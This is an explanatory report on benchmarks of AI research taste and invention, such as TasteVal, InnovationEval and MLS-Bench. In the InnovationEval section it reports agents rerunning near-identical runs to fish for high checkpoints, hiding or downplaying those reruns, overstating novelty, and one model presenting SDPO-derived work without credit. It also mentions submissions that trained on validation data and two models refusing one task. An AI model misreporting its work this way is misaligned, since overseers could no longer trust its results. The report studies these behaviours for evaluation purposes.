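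Both models, like people, match problems far more often than approaches, because an approach is more specific. Llama 4 Scout reaches roughly 30% of the human papers' level on both problems and approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reaches about 10% of that level on problems, 7% on approaches and 2% on research plans. So even before approaches are considered, the models miss most of the specific problems that people chose.

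The evidence that models find the right directions comes mainly from broader labels, such as "agent benchmarking". In automated research, when the setup assigned topics and showed agents each other's work, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals covered tasks that make up about 94% of the task labels on human papers. When the model chose freely, coverage fell to about half, and nearly a quarter of its task labels were agent benchmarking, compared with 9% for people. This is only one model in one area, but it suggests that models may also be weak at choosing problems when nobody gives them a topic.

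Eleven reviewers also rated 192 proposals and human papers from 0 to 100 without being told which were which. The proposals scored only 4 points lower on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. The gap in expected success was 15 points among proposals and papers with a counterpart in the other group and 26 among those without one, so the unmatched proposals did not look like good ideas that the field had overlooked. But the reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have made them rate those proposals lower.

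None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, so the scores may understate what AI could do by the end of the year.

### Training models to pick winners

All these tests used models with no training for the task. Two groups have tried to train models for it, one using leaderboard results and the other using citations. Both groups count an answer as correct only if the model makes the right choice and still does so when the two options are swapped.

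| | Trained on leaderboards | Trained on citations |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which idea scored higher on this benchmark? | Which paper has more citations? |
| Training pairs | 10,619 | 720,341 |
| Best trained model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
| Accuracy before training | 20.1% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy after training | 77.1% | 82.7% |
| Strongest untrained rival | GPT-5, 61.1% | GPT-5.4, 81.6% |
| Same trained model on later papers | 45.7%, in other fields | 83.1% |

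*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) took its pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. Language models turned each benchmark into a research goal and each paper into a description of its method without the results. The best version of Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, learned by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce the correct answers to examples. Versions that also had to give reasons learned by reinforcement learning and reached about 71% accuracy.

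The model scored 77.1% on ideas it had not seen, but those ideas competed on many of the same language benchmarks, and in the same years, as the ideas in its training data. It could have learned which families of methods did well on each benchmark. A harder test used 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 or later. The trained Qwen models scored between 41% and 49%, except for one unfinished version that scored lower, and GPT-5 scored 46%.

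Comparing these scores with 25%, the chance of guessing correctly in both orders, assumes that the two guesses are unrelated. A model that picks an idea at random and sticks with it in both orders would score 50%. On the main test, the trained models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. If they were equally consistent here, guessing would score about 43%, so the models may have learned little that carries over to other fields.

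Results were more encouraging on another outside test, which used 1,750 pairs that a different team had assembled from several fields. One of the trained models scored 67.5%, while GPT-4.1, which could also search for related papers, scored 51.4%. Mule and colleagues also checked whether the models relied on shortcuts, and found that nearly all the trained models favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One model's explanations for its choices sometimes called an idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. Newer methods do usually win on leaderboards, but favoring them doesn't help a researcher choose between two new ideas.

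In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of two papers had more citations. They drew on 2.1 million papers published through 2024, and paired papers from the same field and period where one had significantly more citations than the other. The model saw only the titles, abstracts and dates. For each pair, it wrote several answers with its reasoning, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for that pair more likely.

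Their best model, based on Qwen3-30B, beat GPT-5.4 by 11 pairs out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers, with 87.5% against 83.5%. Still, training raised a fairly small model to roughly the level of a much stronger one. TastyBench's scores are far lower, but it ranks papers on one narrow subject, including many with similar citation rates, while Tong and colleagues chose pairs with a clear difference.

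The skill carried over to unfamiliar papers better than in the leaderboard study. Training raised accuracy on 2025 papers from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics, and from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics. Tong and colleagues also tested pairs linked to the same faculty member and pairs on closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the model had learned more than which researchers and topics are popular.

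They then used a smaller trained judge to train another model to propose ideas. This model reads a paper and suggests several follow-up projects. The judge compares every pair of suggestions, and each suggestion's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. After training, the model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

This result is harder to interpret, because three other language models decided the winners and nobody carried out the ideas. A control experiment whose judge had no citation training still reached 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning which ideas language models pick, with citations adding less than 10 points.

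### Popularity and importance

Predicting citations well may not require an understanding of what makes research important. *MIRAI* (2026) describes more than a decade of work on citation prediction, much of it using simple statistical models that relied on features such as author and venue, with no understanding of the research. Tong and colleagues' judge works from the text, but it can also succeed by picking fashionable topics. In one published example, it correctly favored a paper on training algorithms over one on synthetic data, and its stated reasons included the topic's relevance and "citation momentum."

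The same judge predicted online attention (86.3%) almost as well as it predicted conference reviewers' scores (88.5%), as we would expect from a model that has learned what interests people. Interest and importance often coincide, but a researcher with good taste is most valuable when they don't, for example when an unfashionable problem is about to become important.

Citations may also become a worse measure as AI writes more of the literature. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that models from different companies tended to cite the same papers when choosing by title and abstract, while experts choosing from the same set showed no such pattern. The experiment covered only one topic. If the pattern holds more generally, a model trained on future citations would partly learn which papers other models tend to cite.

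Leaderboards and citation counts include only ideas that someone thought worth trying and then publishing. A researcher has to choose from a much larger set of ideas, most of which would fail. Rejecting many hopeless ideas takes a different skill from telling which of two good published methods is slightly better. A good idea that the field ignored also counts as a failure by these measures.

In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3 generate 200 ideas from literature published before June 2023. An idea scored well if a similar paper appeared in the next 30 months and attracted citations or got into a leading conference, and it scored zero if nothing similar appeared. Among the 100 ideas from a system that could search the literature, those that another model rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that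 only sound novel. But truly novel ideas are less likely to resemble anything published within 30 months, so even perfect novelty ratings might correlate negatively with the scores.

Proposals that resemble a field's work aren't necessarily good, either. In IdeaTaste, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings, averaging 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching but got the best ratings of the six models, averaging 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. The reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, but the difference between these two is large.

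### Have the models already seen the answers?

A model trained on a paper may also have learned how the paper was received. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found a weak correlation, about 0.15 across 17 models, between how well models recall a paper and how often it is cited. The correlation was stronger for papers from 2024, which had almost no citations when the models were trained, so memorized citation counts can't fully explain it.

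Tests of prediction should use only papers that appeared after the model's training data ends, but researchers sometimes get this wrong. Jiang's cutoff for the literature was June 2023, while Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, so the model may have been trained on six months of the research it was supposed to predict. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between Jiang's two systems, which used the same model. Asking a model whether it recognizes a paper is also unreliable. In the test on safety papers, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that it recognized a paper from December 2025, although the model came out in October 2025.

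Contamination does not seem to explain the main results of the larger studies. Tong and colleagues found that training still helped on papers published after the underlying models were released. In IdeaTaste, the two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four that might have seen some of the answers reached 14%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data ends in March 2026, did no better, relative to the human level, on papers from before that date than on later ones.

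### Learning from imperfect labels

Despite these objections, the records may still be useful for training. Suppose the better paper gets more citations in 70% of pairs, and the worse paper gets more in the other 30% purely by luck. A model could then predict which paper gets more citations at most 70% of the time, and it would reach 70% by always picking the better paper. With enough examples, these random errors cancel out, and the model can become more accurate than its labels at identifying the better paper. But if the worse paper gets more citations in those 30% because its subject is fashionable, the errors are systematic and don't cancel out, so a model can raise its score by learning which subjects are fashionable.

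Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a study, given only its question and theoretical framing. In management research, the best single model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The majority vote of experienced editors and board members was right 41.6% of the time, and leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. Individual experts hardly agreed with one another, so the journals' accumulated decisions, though noisy, contained a pattern that was difficult to see in any one person's judgment.

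Unlike the experts, however, the model had been trained on thousands of the journals' decisions. Its advantage shows that it can predict what those journals publish. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy and don't claim it measures true quality. But they argue it is a better label than citations, because it records a judgment made before anyone knew how influential the paper would be.

The most informative test would be to have a trained judge choose projects, then carry out both its choices and some it rejected, and compare the results. Neither of the two ML training studies did this. Mule and colleagues say they have not measured whether their model helps to shortlist ideas, and Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of the generated ideas in future work. For AI research, a model that predicts leaderboard results could save computing time even if it could not judge which research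 is important, provided a person had already chosen the benchmark. AI companies may also have better training data than the public record, since their logs include failed experiments that nobody published.

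## Experiment design and interpretation compared with human experts

The tests described so far compare a model's judgments with expert opinion or existing research. TasteVal, which measures only experimental taste, scores a model's choices by their results. Human experts attempt the same tasks under the same limits.

### How a run works

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks and spent about 30 hours on each. The tasks involve text and images, and include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences, and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret so that no model can train on the solutions, but this means outsiders can't check how much judgment the tasks require. Jaffe and Sherburn left the nine-language task out of the benchmark and published it to show how a run works. In that task, an agent picks training text that includes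 Basque and Zulu.

The model under test acts as the Researcher. It reads the instructions and data, can search the web, and describes each experiment in words. In the published example, the first experiment is a simple baseline that gives each language an equal share of the training text, about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering. If a language has too little text, its documents are repeated, so most Zulu documents appear four or five times. The Researcher requests the error on each language to help judge whether later changes are improvements.

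Another model, the Coder, writes the code and runs it on one H100. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether it is working for a model or a person. It reports what happened without interpreting the results or suggesting what to try next. Two monitoring models enforce this division. One rejects descriptions that contain code or leave important decisions to the Coder, and the other sends back reports that contain advice or reveal the hidden test score. The Coder therefore can't make up for a Researcher's poor judgment, and programming skill gives the Researcher little advantage.

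During an experiment, the Researcher can watch the training curves, ask about progress or cancel the run. It then reads the report and plans the next experiment. The attempt ends after 40 H100-hours or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. Only time when the chip is busy counts toward the 40 hours, so thinking between experiments uses none of them. No expert reached the 120-hour limit, and only 1.3% of the models' attempts did.

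Working through a Coder might put a model at a disadvantage, since it can't see the code or the raw logs. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had Opus 4.8 do the Coder's job as well as its own, with six attempts at each task. It did about as well as it had through the Coder, at about half the cost. For this model, at least, working through a Coder doesn't seem to lower performance much.

### The experts

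The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. Before the task, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the field and writing a short literature review. The experts then directed the same Coder as the models, with the same budgets. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

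At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's score is its average over six attempts. The model's average is thus compared with the best result from about three people, which is a higher standard than a typical expert would set. It may not be the highest people could set, though. *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, cautions that the experts may not represent the most experienced researchers.

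The experts also had to get used to an unusual way of working. In the attempts that set the baseline, the monitor rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per attempt, compared with 0.5 for the best model. Three quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for missing details. These rejections used no computing time, and they were 69% less frequent in the last 10 hours of computing than in the first 10, so people evidently learned what the Coder needed. The experts might still have done somewhat better with practice, or with their usual tools.

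### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste with a compute multiplier, which is how many times less experimental computing a researcher needs than the expert baseline to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2x. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores, $s$:

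$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's GPU-hours to reach } s}{\text{model's GPU-hours to reach } s}$$

Whoever finished with the lower score counts as having used all 40 hours. The performance multiplier excludes computing time and compares only the final results, on the scale where the deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

The following made-up scores show how the two measures behave:

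| GPU-hours used | Older model | Expert | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The older model finishes at 0.8, which the expert reached after 10 hours. Its compute multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x, and its performance multiplier is 0.8x. The newer model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2x, and its performance multiplier is 1.1x. The newer model's compute multiplier is eight times the older one's, but its final score is less than 40% higher. Each doubling of computing time adds only 0.1 to the score, so a slightly better final score can require much more computing.

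The compute multiplier compares hours at the same score, so it doesn't depend on the score's units. But it becomes uninformative when a model is much better or worse than the expert. Once a model passes the expert's final score, the multiplier measures only how quickly the model reached that score, not how much further it goes. A very weak model may never reach even the score of the expert's first submission, which leaves no hours to compare.

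Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4, the newest with Opus 5.0, and only those in between directly with the experts. They put the results on a single scale using models that they can compare with two of these references. For example, if a new model needed half as much compute as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 needed three quarters as much as the expert, the new model's multiplier would be 2 × 1.33, or about 2.7x. The figures for the newest models therefore depend on a conversion rate that varies as much as ninefold between tasks.

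### The results

Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
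| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above the experts' score. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one task, but excluding it for everyone leaves Opus 5.5's multiplier almost unchanged at 2.25x. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt.

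A multiplier of 2.3x means that, on tasks like these, Opus 5.5 would reach the expert's score in less than half the time on the same chip. As Exame points out, it doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times better than a researcher at research in general. It also doesn't mean that a company could manage with half as many chips, because someone who runs ten experiments one after another can learn from each before planning the next, which isn't possible when all ten run at once on ten chips.

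The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier, measured on the same attempts, doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) over the whole period, with no statistically significant change of pace. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier by about 60%, much as in the made-up example. The three-month figure measures how quickly models are learning to save computing time, while the 14.6-month figure measures how quickly the result of a 40-hour project is improving.

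Measuring progress in doublings also hides some of the acceleration in final results. The performance multiplier rose by 0.48 in the two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and by 0.44 in less than a year between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. The first increase more than tripled a low score, while the second added 60% to a higher one, so the second looks slower when counted in doublings. These comparisons are between individual models and have wide uncertainty intervals, but they suggest that the two measures differ less than their doubling times imply.

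The acceleration in the compute multiplier doesn't depend on one or two models. When Jaffe and Sherburn left out the two newest, the typical estimate of the doubling time was still 3.0 months. They are less sure when the acceleration began. When they resampled the data, the change fell at the release of GPT-5.2 about half the time, and mostly at a nearby release otherwise. In *Import AI 476* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cites the trend among his reasons for expecting self-improving AI sooner.

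Newer models also make better use of a large compute budget. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved on their chosen solution after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often found one solution that worked and then spent most of the remaining time adjusting its settings.

### Interpreting noisy results

Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores, because the starting values and the order of the data are partly random. A researcher who tries a change and sees a small improvement has to decide whether the change caused it. Suppose that the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.01. If the researcher trains $n$ models with the change and $n$ without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

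$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With one run per condition, the standard error of the difference is 0.014, so an improvement of 0.01 is weak evidence of a real effect. Running each condition four times reduces the standard error to 0.007 but takes four times as much computing.

The risk of mistaking noise for an improvement grows with the number of ideas tested. If a researcher tests 20 changes once each and none has any effect, the best will typically still look about 0.019 better than the average. A researcher who is hill-climbing would keep that change and build later experiments on it.

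In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant. Opus 4.8 was also slightly more likely to chase random improvements in the validation score when it did its own coding than when it worked through the Coder.

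The experts who set the baseline proposed 49 experiments per attempt, usually with a single change in each, and canceled about five. Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and canceled fewer than one. It tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely gave up on an idea partway through and mostly canceled because of bugs. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to see what caused an effect and to stop early if the idea is failing. The experts also asked for more information while they waited. They put a median of 28 questions per attempt to the model that answered questions about the Coder's progress, whereas 31% of the models' attempts included no questions.

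Yet Fable 5.1's average score was higher than the experts'. Its habits probably did little harm here because the designers deliberately chose tasks with low scoring noise. The strongest models were also good at picking a final solution whose score held up on the hidden test data. When the budget is limited and the score is reliable, it can make sense to try a new idea instead of repeating an experiment.

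The habit would do more harm in research whose product is a conclusion. If a researcher reports that repeating scarce text helps a model learn Zulu, and the effect is only noise, no hidden test set will correct the mistake. TasteVal measures interpretation only through its influence on the final score, so a model could misunderstand why its solution works and still do well.

### Predicting results and thinking longer

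A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. To test this ability, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts by people and models. They showed a model the task, a description of one experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores, then asked it to predict that experiment's validation score.

Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt. If scores had been changing by 0.04 and the prediction was off by 0.02, the scaled error was 0.5. Always predicting the most recent score gives an average scaled error of 0.61, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.56. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because results are partly random. They reran 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that the average scaled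 error could not fall below about 0.21.

The models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. They may be closer to the limit than that suggests, because the estimated limit leaves out variation in how the Coder implements the same description. But the error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. Either small improvements in prediction save a lot of computing, or the compute multiplier has risen quickly for other reasons, such as better first guesses.

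Models also do better if they think more between experiments. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58x at low reasoning effort, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at the maximum. In another version, the model had to keep working while an experiment ran until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it stop an experiment. It also canceled more than twice as many experiments as Opus 5.0 normally did at maximum effort, and searched the literature more widely.

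On the six tasks used for a direct comparison, this version needed 1.38 times less computing than Opus 5.0 at maximum effort but cost 53% more. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference. If the improvement is real, some of the experts' advantage in method is probably habit, which better instructions could change without a better model. The saving in computing would also matter to a laboratory with plenty of money for running models but few chips for experiments.

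### Recombining known methods

A high compute multiplier could come from original ideas or from skillful use of existing ones. To find out which, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. The examples below apply the classes to the nine-language task.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe with adjusted settings | A standard quality filter with a new threshold |
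| Composed | A new combination of published parts | A published filter combined with a published rule for repeating scarce text |
| Modified | A published part with a changed structure | A filter that works in a different way from the published one |
| Invented | At least one part that the literature does not contain | A new kind of selection method |

None of the 540 submissions was invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of attempts, including failed experiments, and found no inventions. Most submissions from attempts with a compute multiplier below 0.5x were tuned, while most above that level were composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model.

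The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The absence of inventions therefore reflects the tasks more than any difference between people and models. With 40 GPU-hours, combining known methods may be the better strategy. The standard for invention is also strict, since a thorough search will turn up a precedent for many ideas that seemed new to the person who had them. TasteVal can't show whether models can invent new methods, because its tasks did not require invention.

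### Hiding the metric

Outside a benchmark, researchers have to devise their own measure of success, and may later discover that it rewards the wrong thing. Jaffe and Sherburn adapted four tasks to be closer to this situation. The Researcher was told that a hidden test would score its work, but not how. It had no validation set, validation scores or scoring code.

| | Metric visible | Metric hidden | Share of the multiplier kept (95% interval) |
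|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12x | 0.54x | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14x | 0.057x | 40% (13–110%) |

Both models' compute multipliers fell by roughly half. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from a severe loss to none. The experts knew the metric when they set the baseline and would presumably have done worse without it, so 0.54x understates how Opus 5.0 would compare with experts who had the same information.

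In almost every attempt, both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 usually held out some of its training data, but the resulting scores were often a poor guide to the hidden ones because the held-out data shared the training pool's peculiarities. In the nine-language task, for example, the pool contains spam and navigation menus while the test consists of cleaned text, so a model could score better on held-out data by getting better at predicting spam.

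Opus 5.0 chose its tests more sensibly than the older model, but both lost a similar share of their multipliers. If that pattern held for other models, hiding the metric would lower the scores without slowing the trend. Two models and four tasks are too few to establish the pattern.

### Taste or optimization?

A high score on TasteVal may not be evidence of taste. The compute multiplier counts any way of reaching a given score sooner. A model that remembers thousands of published recipes could pick a good one at the start and get a high multiplier while learning little from its experiments. Researchers usually use "taste" more broadly, to include a sense of which results would matter and of when a metric has stopped measuring what they care about.

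Several findings support this doubt. The best submissions mostly recombined known methods, models did worse without a visible metric, and Fable 5.1 scored above the experts despite giving less attention to noise. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves think that most progress on TasteVal has come from better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of existing methods, and they warn that progress may slow if further gains require original ideas.

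On the other hand, the experts faced the same metric and also relied on known methods. Choosing among those methods is a large part of everyday ML research, and someone who chooses well needs fewer experiments. Recalling known methods also doesn't obviously explain why newer models continue to improve after 30 hours, when they have already made the easy choices. A version of the test in which models had to choose all their experiments in advance would help to distinguish recall from learning through experiments. If they did much worse without seeing any results, much of their success must come from learning from experiments.

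Cheating doesn't seem to explain the scores. An AI auditor checked every attempt for results obtained in ways the task did not allow, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed the suspicious cases by hand. They found no violations in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Across all models, the most common violation in invalid submissions was training on the validation data.

Jaffe and Sherburn expect some features of the benchmark to make models look better than they would in a company's research. Scoring is quick and reliable, one chip is enough, and nobody has to coordinate with others. They rate their tasks at 7.5 out of 16 on METR's messiness rubric, which is near the top of the range for METR's original tasks, but note that the missing kinds of messiness are among the most important in frontier research. Other features probably make models look worse. The developers put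 little effort into finding the best scaffold for each model, and kept the same Coder although better models were available. They also spent about a thirtieth as much on an attempt by the best model as on an attempt by an expert.

The pace of improvement is also uncertain in both directions. If AI companies have not yet trained their models specifically for experimental taste, progress could speed up when they start. Large laboratories also run many experiments at once, and models may be getting better at planning those faster than at planning one experiment at a time. But models could be improving more slowly at choosing problems than at anything TasteVal measures, in which case the three-month doubling would overstate how quickly their research taste as a whole is improving.

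## Can models come up with new machine-learning methods?

A model could do well on TasteVal's tasks by combining known methods, and neither the models nor the experts produced anything that Jaffe and Sherburn would call an invention. A test of invention needs a problem that known methods don't solve well. But if a model fails to solve an open problem, nobody can tell whether success was possible with the time and chips available. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a problem that people solved recently, giving the model the same starting point, and measuring how much of the human improvement it recovers. The score is calculated as in TasteVal, except that 0 is the best earlier method's result and 1 is the new human method's. The model can use a different method from the human one, but its training data must end before the solution appeared, and it must not be able to look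 the solution up.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether agents could come up with new methods, using five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code and left the data, the older methods and the scoring scripts. They then put the method back to check that it still reached roughly the published scores. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the method from the paper. Someone who ran each task only once could easily have missed that success.

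### InnovationEval and self-distillation

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a larger test of this kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, 75 times the budget of a TasteVal attempt, and asked them to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Post-training improves a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. Neither agent could use the internet.

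The human result for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). SDPO addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as programming exercises. The model usually gets a single score for each attempt, which carries little information when the attempt is long. If a 300-line program crashes, the score doesn't show which line was at fault, so training discourages the good lines along with the bad one.

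A crash usually also produces an error message, which SDPO uses. The model sees the feedback on its attempt and re-estimates how likely it would be to write each word. Suppose it originally gave a probability of 90% to a line that reads past the end of a list. After seeing the error message, it might give that line 10% and hardly change its estimates for the rest. Training then moves the model's original probabilities toward the revised ones, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake. Distillation normally means training one model to imitate another, often stronger, model, but here the teacher is the same model when it has also seen the feedback.

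Neither agent came close to SDPO's improvement. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Sol's method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the changes within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents reported results that overstated how well their methods worked. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely, and the transcripts show that both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and for some of the metrics, and Sol left its reruns out.

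Repeating a run is also the standard way to measure noise, and agents can use it properly, although in InnovationEval they used it to make a method look better. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a competition in which agents tried to speed up model training, and gave them an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, they also found that results vary a little even with the same random seed, because the chips are not perfectly consistent. This variation is much smaller than that between seeds, so an agent could compare two methods more precisely by giving them the same seed.

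The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had contributed little, and barely mentioned the earlier work that the models had identified in their reasoning as the basis for the methods. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all of an agent's claims, which reduces the value of handing it the research.

### Models that already knew the method

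Newer models came out before Epoch finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building its method from a partial version of SDPO. It presented the method without mentioning SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several negative experiments and presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change accounted for little of its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

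Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. This makes the main result harder to interpret, because a good idea with a faulty implementation can score as badly as a bad idea. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO even though it seems to have known that SDPO had worked for other people. An agent that thought of something similar by itself would have had even less reason to keep going. The low scores therefore don't show that the agents had no promising ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that agents in the project by Kirgis and colleagues also dropped directions that expert reviewers had found impressive.

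The comparison with SDPO also sets a high standard, because Epoch chose a paper whose method had worked. Other teams were presumably trying to improve the same kind of training at the time, and a typical team with 3,000 GPU-hours might have recovered none of the gain. The published result doesn't show how well people would have done under the agents' limits. But the agents received a working codebase, a strong baseline and a problem on which a large improvement was known to be possible, an advantage researchers rarely have.

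Rediscovery tests also go out of date once the paper they are based on enters the training data. Epoch plans to repeat the exercise and will need a recent result each time.

### Methods that have to work in several settings

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks in 12 domains, from language models to robotics and weather forecasting. It can therefore show how often models succeed and on what kinds of problem, which a test with one target can't. In each task, the agent must design a better version of one component, such as the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The agent receives the full code of at least three strong human methods, including the best one the team could reproduce, so it gains little by remembering a known method. It can change only the component it is meant to improve, and where a task involves the model's design, a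 size limit prevents the agent from winning with a bigger model.

A useful method has to work beyond the case for which someone developed it. Each MLS-Bench task therefore has at least three settings, which may be different datasets, environments or model sizes. Within a setting, the scale gives the worst human method 0 and the best one 50 on each metric. The task score is the geometric mean of the scores in the separate settings, which for three settings is

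$$S = \sqrt[3]{s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3}$$

A method that scores 60, 60 and 5 in three settings has an ordinary average of about 42 but a geometric mean of only 26, so good scores in two settings can't make up for failure in the third.

The best human methods averaged 42.6, which is below 50 because different methods often win in different settings. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 28.1 with the first version it tested and 36.0 with its final submission, after at most three tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished at 34.9 and GPT-5.4 at 27.8. An agent could have matched the human score by resubmitting the best method it had been given, so on average the agents' attempts at something new made the results worse.

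However, Opus 4.6 outscored the human methods in optimization and theory (50.1 to 41.3) and in robotics (45.6 to 41.7). The improvements that agents made between their first and final versions also tended to transfer. Most models' first attempts scored lower in a setting that Lyu and colleagues had marked in advance as unlike the others, but the gap shrank by the final submission.

Lyu and colleagues then gave agents various kinds of additional help, usually on a smaller group of tasks.

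| Help provided | Result |
|---|---|
| Many independent first proposals, or more rounds of testing | Scores often rose on simpler tasks but soon leveled off; on a complex deep-learning task they stayed below the best human method |
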